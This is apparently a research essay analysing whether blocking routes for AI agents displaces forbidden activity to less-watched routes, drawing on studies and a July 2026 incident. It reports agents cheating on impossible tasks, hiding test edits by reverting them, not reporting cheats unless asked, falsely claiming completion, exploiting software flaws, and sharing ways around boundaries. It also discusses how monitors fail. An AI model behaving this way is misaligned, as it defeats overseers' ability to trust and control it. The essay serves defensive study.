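A developer in this position should close the poorly watched routes first, because activity displaced from them will move to routes where the developer can see it. But the developer can only close the routes it knows about.

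The formula also treats an act as harmless once the developer detects it. That is reasonable if staff can stop the act or undo it in time. If an agent could do serious damage within seconds, the total number of acts, detected or not, would matter more, and closing the watched route would be right even at 60% displacement.

When the developer monitors all routes equally well or equally badly, the break-even displacement rate is 100%, so closing one route helps unless all the activity on it moves to other routes. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI was probably closer to this case, because the automated monitors weren't running.

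### Whether the aim survives a block

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, gave 12 AI models 89 computing tasks, first in an open environment and then under a strict security policy. The policy allowed connections only to listed internet addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator powers. Few additional agents gave up under the policy. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that stopped early rose from 2.4% to 2.7%. The success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, mostly because more agents ran out of time or produced wrong answers. In 200 runs that the researchers read closely, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a missing tool from source code.

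These workarounds stayed within the policy, and an employer would want a good engineer to do the same. The result supports the first premise for ordinary aims, but it doesn't show that agents will break a rule to get past a block.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested that more directly. Three coding agents faced temptations such as an official service that refused their request, next to an older one marked "do not use". A filter, which Dhuri calls a gate, blocked and logged forbidden requests. Whenever the official service refused them, the agents behind the gate ended by reporting the refusal, although one tried the forbidden service first. Across three kinds of temptation, agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs. All five runs used OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, which made such attempts in one run out of six and in one case made seven forbidden requests. The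 other two agents made none in 60 runs, though their true rate could still be as high as about 6%. So the premise seems to hold for some agents much more than for others.

An agent may also fail to recognise a boundary. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, nobody told the agents about the policy, so each restriction appeared as an ordinary error. A deliberate block then looks much like a broken connection, and an agent could look for another route in good faith. Dhuri's gate identified itself when it refused a request, which may be one reason so few agents persisted. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access. An agent that is told it has no access, and then finds that it does, may conclude that the systems it has reached aren't real.

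The first premise would be false for better-aligned agents if they wanted to finish the task only by permitted means. There is some evidence that this is achievable. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave 60 such tasks to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which cheated on 22. Adding one sentence telling it not to tailor its code to the tests cut this to 1, and the model did about as well as before on the ordinary versions.

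Some of this cheating didn't fit the premise, because the agents weren't persisting after failed attempts. In Ghosh's first study, agents wrote 16 of 55 cheats before running a single test, taking a shortcut they saw. A longer string of failures also didn't make cheating more likely.

Good behaviour may not last as tasks get harder. In Thaman's tests, even the two Claude models that never cheated on the standard tasks did so occasionally on the harder ones, though increases that small could be chance. At a rate of 1%, a company that ran 100,000 hard tasks would still see cheating in about 1,000 of them. Better alignment means the argument applies to fewer agents, but it doesn't change the other three premises for the rest.

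### Whether another route is open and the agent can use it

Blocking an action seldom removes every way to reach an ordinary goal. The strict policy in *Permission Denied* broke the standard solution to 39 of the 89 tasks, but 32 of those tasks still had a permitted solution. On those 32, the agents' success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

Forbidden aims may have fewer substitutes, because a developer can design an environment with nothing forbidden in reach. The number of substitutes also depends on the agent. Zhong and colleagues closed one way of cheating by making the test files read-only. This worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests. It was less effective against OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, which each made substantial use of four different methods.

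Early in 2026 the third premise was probably the weakest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says the investigator who tested Anthropic's defences found models "comically bad" at key parts of the process. The July incident, in which agents combined several previously unknown software flaws, suggests that this weakness didn't last long.

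Greater capability strengthens the third premise most directly. It could also strengthen the second, since a flaw that no agent could exploit last year may be exploitable this year. But developers can use the same capability to look for flaws first. OpenAI is investing in using its models to test its isolation continuously, and Anthropic asks new models to try to escape, under supervision, so that staff can fix what they find. An agent needs only one serious flaw that the developer hasn't fixed, but the developer knows the system and can start looking before any agent runs in it. It is unclear which side gains more from better models.

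Whether the first premise holds has no simple relation to a model's capability. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of all the impossible tasks in Ghosh's first study, compared with 2.8% for the larger Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. Training seems to matter more. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. One cheated in 0.6% of runs, while the other, whose later training relied mostly on reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

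A more capable agent also has less need to cheat on any given task, because it can more often succeed honestly. But people will probably respond by giving it harder tasks.

### Whether the developer watches the other route less

The fourth premise is often true by default. Developers put monitors where they expect trouble, so a route nobody has thought of is usually unmonitored. According to 80,000 Hours, the investigator at Anthropic found computing jobs that ran outside its monitoring.

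Displacement can matter even if an agent doesn't prefer unwatched routes, but it would be worse if the agent did. Ghosh tested for this preference directly. A notice saying "This session is recorded" had cut Sonnet's cheating, and some runs also offered a second tool whose description falsely called it unrecorded. If the notice had only led the model to hide its cheating, the cheating should have returned through the second tool.

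| Condition | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 24 |
| "This session is recorded" | 6 |
| Recorded, plus a tool described as unrecorded | 4 |

The model opened the unrecorded tool in 7 runs, mostly as a scratchpad, but did not use it for any of the last four cheats. This is good evidence against complete displacement, though the experiment had only a 41% chance of detecting an effect half that size.

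The unrecorded tool was also a poor substitute because the model still had to submit its code, where the cheat would be visible whichever tool had written it. Agents might respond differently to a channel that hid both the work and the result.

Displaced activity can be easier to see than the original because a detour takes more steps. On the 32 affected tasks in *Permission Denied*, the agents' successful runs used 70% more text and took 36% longer than their successful runs in the open environment. Long, unusual runs give a monitor more to notice. If they make the chance of noticing displaced activity (q) higher than the chance of noticing the original (p), closing the route reduces unseen activity unless displacement exceeds 100%.

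### How agents differ from people and firms

In Becker's theory, people stop because they expect a penalty. It isn't obvious that a model expects penalties once its training is finished, or that ending its run makes it worse off. If penalties don't matter to agents, a block can only make a route harder to use, and we should expect agents to give up less often than people. Yet Ghosh's notices changed agents' behaviour with no penalty attached, and were much more effective than a sign asking thieves not to steal cars would be. The most effective notice didn't mention an observer.

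Agents can also share the cost of finding a substitute. In the earlier example, channel B cost 40 to set up and saved 4 per act, so an actor who planned only three acts had no reason to switch. If four such actors share one set-up, their twelve acts save 48, which is more than the set-up cost. People share discoveries too, as hijackers did through news reports, but a smuggler who finds a new route has a reason to keep it secret. The agents in the July incident mostly didn't keep their discoveries secret. METR found that some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that others could learn from the results.

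The number of agents also matters. Suppose one agent in 10,000 finds a way around a boundary. Someone who runs a single agent will probably never see it happen, but a company that runs 20,000 has an 86% chance that at least one will succeed. If agents can pass on what they learn, one success may be enough for others to get around the boundary too.

Other differences favour the developer. Unlike police dealing with burglars, a developer can stop every copy of a model at once and retrain it. It can also repeat the same situation thousands of times with a route open or closed. The Bogotá trial took eight months and needed a city's police force, whereas Ghosh's test of displacement cost $58.24 in model fees.

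Developers can also ask an agent what it did. When Ghosh requested a final report, the models admitted all 55 of the cheats in the first study. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. Few bankers would disclose their WhatsApp messages as readily. However, the request invited disclosure, and a model trained to please the report's reader might disclose less.

Repeated testing works only if agents behave the same way outside the tests. The model that Anthropic trained on exploitable environments is a warning, because it still appeared well behaved when no grader was evident.

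Displacement rates from policing or banking are a poor guide to the rates for agents, which could be higher or lower. The conditions that produce displacement probably apply to agents better than the rates do, and developers can test them with little effort.

### What boundaries do well

An imperfect boundary can still make forbidden activity expensive. Davidovich and colleagues ran two tasks 100 times each in every environment, and the strict policy roughly tripled the median cost of a run. An agent with limited time or money may run out before it finds another route, and the longer it looks, the more time staff have to notice.

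Boundaries also make attempts visible. Dhuri's gate blocked and logged all 11 forbidden requests, some of which might otherwise have looked like normal traffic. The earlier arithmetic changes if some of the agents that switch routes run into the closed one first, and the developer follows up every such alert in time to stop them. In the example with 60% displacement, unseen activity then falls if at least 82% of the displaced acts come from agents that triggered an alert first. That is a high threshold, but agents often try the obvious route first.

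Following up every alert could be hard. In *Permission Denied*, a third of the runs under the strict policy hit at least one block while doing ordinary work. If one run in 1,000 were a real attempt to cross a boundary, staff who investigated every block would review more than 300 harmless runs for each real attempt. They would need to distinguish an agent that asked for an unlisted website from one that kept looking for another way to reach it.

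*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a blocked action shows that the block worked, not that the agent is aligned, and that safety assessments rarely count attempted violations. An agent that repeatedly tries to cross a boundary can therefore have a perfect safety record if every attempt is blocked.

Written rules are easier to set up than technical boundaries, but their effects are less predictable. Dhuri gave four agents the same page of rules for writing code. One of them, OpenAI's Codex CLI, applied a rule about repeated requests so strictly that its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents lost less than 2.5 points. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete while failing most of the hidden tests. The rule was ambiguous, so Codex wasn't disobeying it. A technical gate has the same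 effect on every agent, however the agent interprets the rules.

### Comparing the responses

Developers have several ways to reduce displacement, and each attacks a different part of the argument.

| Response | Premise it attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deny by default | Another route is open | Legitimate work fails |
| Measure outcomes | The other route is watched less | Needs a result that someone can check independently |
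| Overlap safeguards | Another route is open, and it is watched less | Computing, staff time and false alarms |
| Audit at random | The other route is watched less | Misses rare acts |
| Offer a permitted way to stop or ask | The aim survives | People have to respond, and agents may give up too soon |
| Change the aim in training | The aim survives | Slow, expensive and hard to verify |

None of these directly addresses the third premise, that the agent can find and use another route. Developers could make this harder by giving agents less time or keeping them from sharing discoveries, which is one reason OpenAI is isolating its workloads more strictly.

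Denying by default means blocking everything the developer hasn't allowed, so that even routes nobody thought of start out closed. Under the strict policy in *Permission Denied*, models lost between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points of success across all 89 tasks, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Thaman's protective measures, however, prevented most cheating with almost no loss of success, probably because they mostly removed things that honest solutions didn't need. On the 50 tasks in *Permission Denied* whose standard solution still worked under the policy, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. A developer can therefore estimate in advance how much a restriction will reduce success by checking which standard solutions it breaks.

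That check would also find tasks that a restriction makes impossible, of which there were seven. Impossible tasks helped to cause the July incident, so a policy that creates them may make agents more likely to try to get around it. Most agents also need some exceptions to do useful work, such as access to the shared service that agents exploited in July.

Measuring outcomes means checking the result of the agent's work, whatever route it took. This is easiest when the task is impossible, because any pass is a cheat even if nobody knows the method. In Ghosh's first study, fixed rules that looked for suspicious actions caught only 27 of the 55 cheats. Few real tasks offer such a clear test, though, and an outcome check misses harm done along the way. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet changed a test and then changed it back, so the final files looked untouched and the change was visible only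 in a log that Sonnet didn't control.

Overlapping safeguards help less when they tend to miss the same things. If two monitors each miss 10% of forbidden acts, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If the second catches only half of what the first misses, together they miss 5%. OpenAI concludes in its technical report on the July incident that security controls must be "robust and independent of one another". Anthropic says it relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. Ghosh found a small example of useful overlap in a later pilot, where an AI judge caught a cheat that the automatic checks had missed, and the checks caught a network connection that the judge had missed.

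The best evidence for random audits is about people, such as thieves deterred by hidden car trackers. Random audits are less suited to rare disasters. If 5 runs in 100,000 contain a serious violation, auditing a random 1% has only about a 5% chance of finding any of them. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had run. AI monitors can read every transcript, so random selection is probably better used for slower checks by people, including checks on whether the monitors work.

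There is fairly strong evidence that giving agents a permitted way to stop can reduce cheating with little loss of performance. Zhong and colleagues let agents report that a task was flawed and end the run. On one set of impossible tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), by researchers at JPMorgan, describes how agents without such an exit can make something up, such as an error code, when their rules leave them no honest answer.

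The reward for stopping is hard to set in training. If success earns 1 point and stopping earns 0.3, an agent that cared only about points would abandon a task it could solve honestly one time in four. It would still cheat if it thought it had an even chance of getting away with it. OpenAI's plan to reward agents for correctly identifying broken tasks avoids some of this, but the grader must then be able to identify them too.

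Changing what an agent aims for is the only response that covers unforeseen routes around a boundary. Liu and colleagues concluded from their simulated laws that exploitation continues until a patch repairs the reward itself. Anthropic found evidence that alignment training can substantially reduce reward hacking. This approach can seriously disrupt development. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

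A changed aim is also hard to verify, because an agent that respects boundaries only during tests looks the same in a test as one that always respects them. This is the strongest reason to keep boundaries even around agents that seem well aligned. If alignment training cut the share of agents willing to cross a boundary from 10% to 1%, and the boundary stopped nine in ten of those still willing, one agent in 1,000 would get through. This assumes the boundary works as well against the remaining 1% as against the original 10%, but the remaining agents may be the most persistent.

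Developers should probably start by removing impossible tasks and giving agents a way to stop, since both take little effort and make agents less likely to look for another route. They should wait to close a well-monitored route until they have some idea where the activity on it would move.

### Predictions that could prove false

If this account is right, experiments on AI agents should give the following results.

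1. Some models should move their cheating to an unrecorded channel if it hides the result as well as the work. The likeliest are models trained on exploitable environments. If even those models don't move, developers can worry much less about agents seeking out unwatched routes.
2. When developers close a route in a random half of runs, the use of other forbidden routes should rise less if agents have a permitted way to stop. An equal rise would suggest that an exit reduces cheating in general without reducing displacement.
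3. Agents that can exchange messages should have a higher displacement rate than isolated agents on the same tasks, and the gap should widen as the number of agents grows. If it doesn't, shared discoveries matter less than the July incident suggests.
4. As models become more capable, a larger share of their attempts to get around a block should succeed, but the share of agents that try should depend mainly on training. If attempts rise with capability across several companies' models, despite similar alignment training, then capability strengthens the first premise too.
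5. The sentence that reduced Sonnet's cheating from 22 tasks to 1 should be less effective on long, difficult tasks. If it works equally well on those, aligned agents defeat the first premise more thoroughly than Thaman's results imply.
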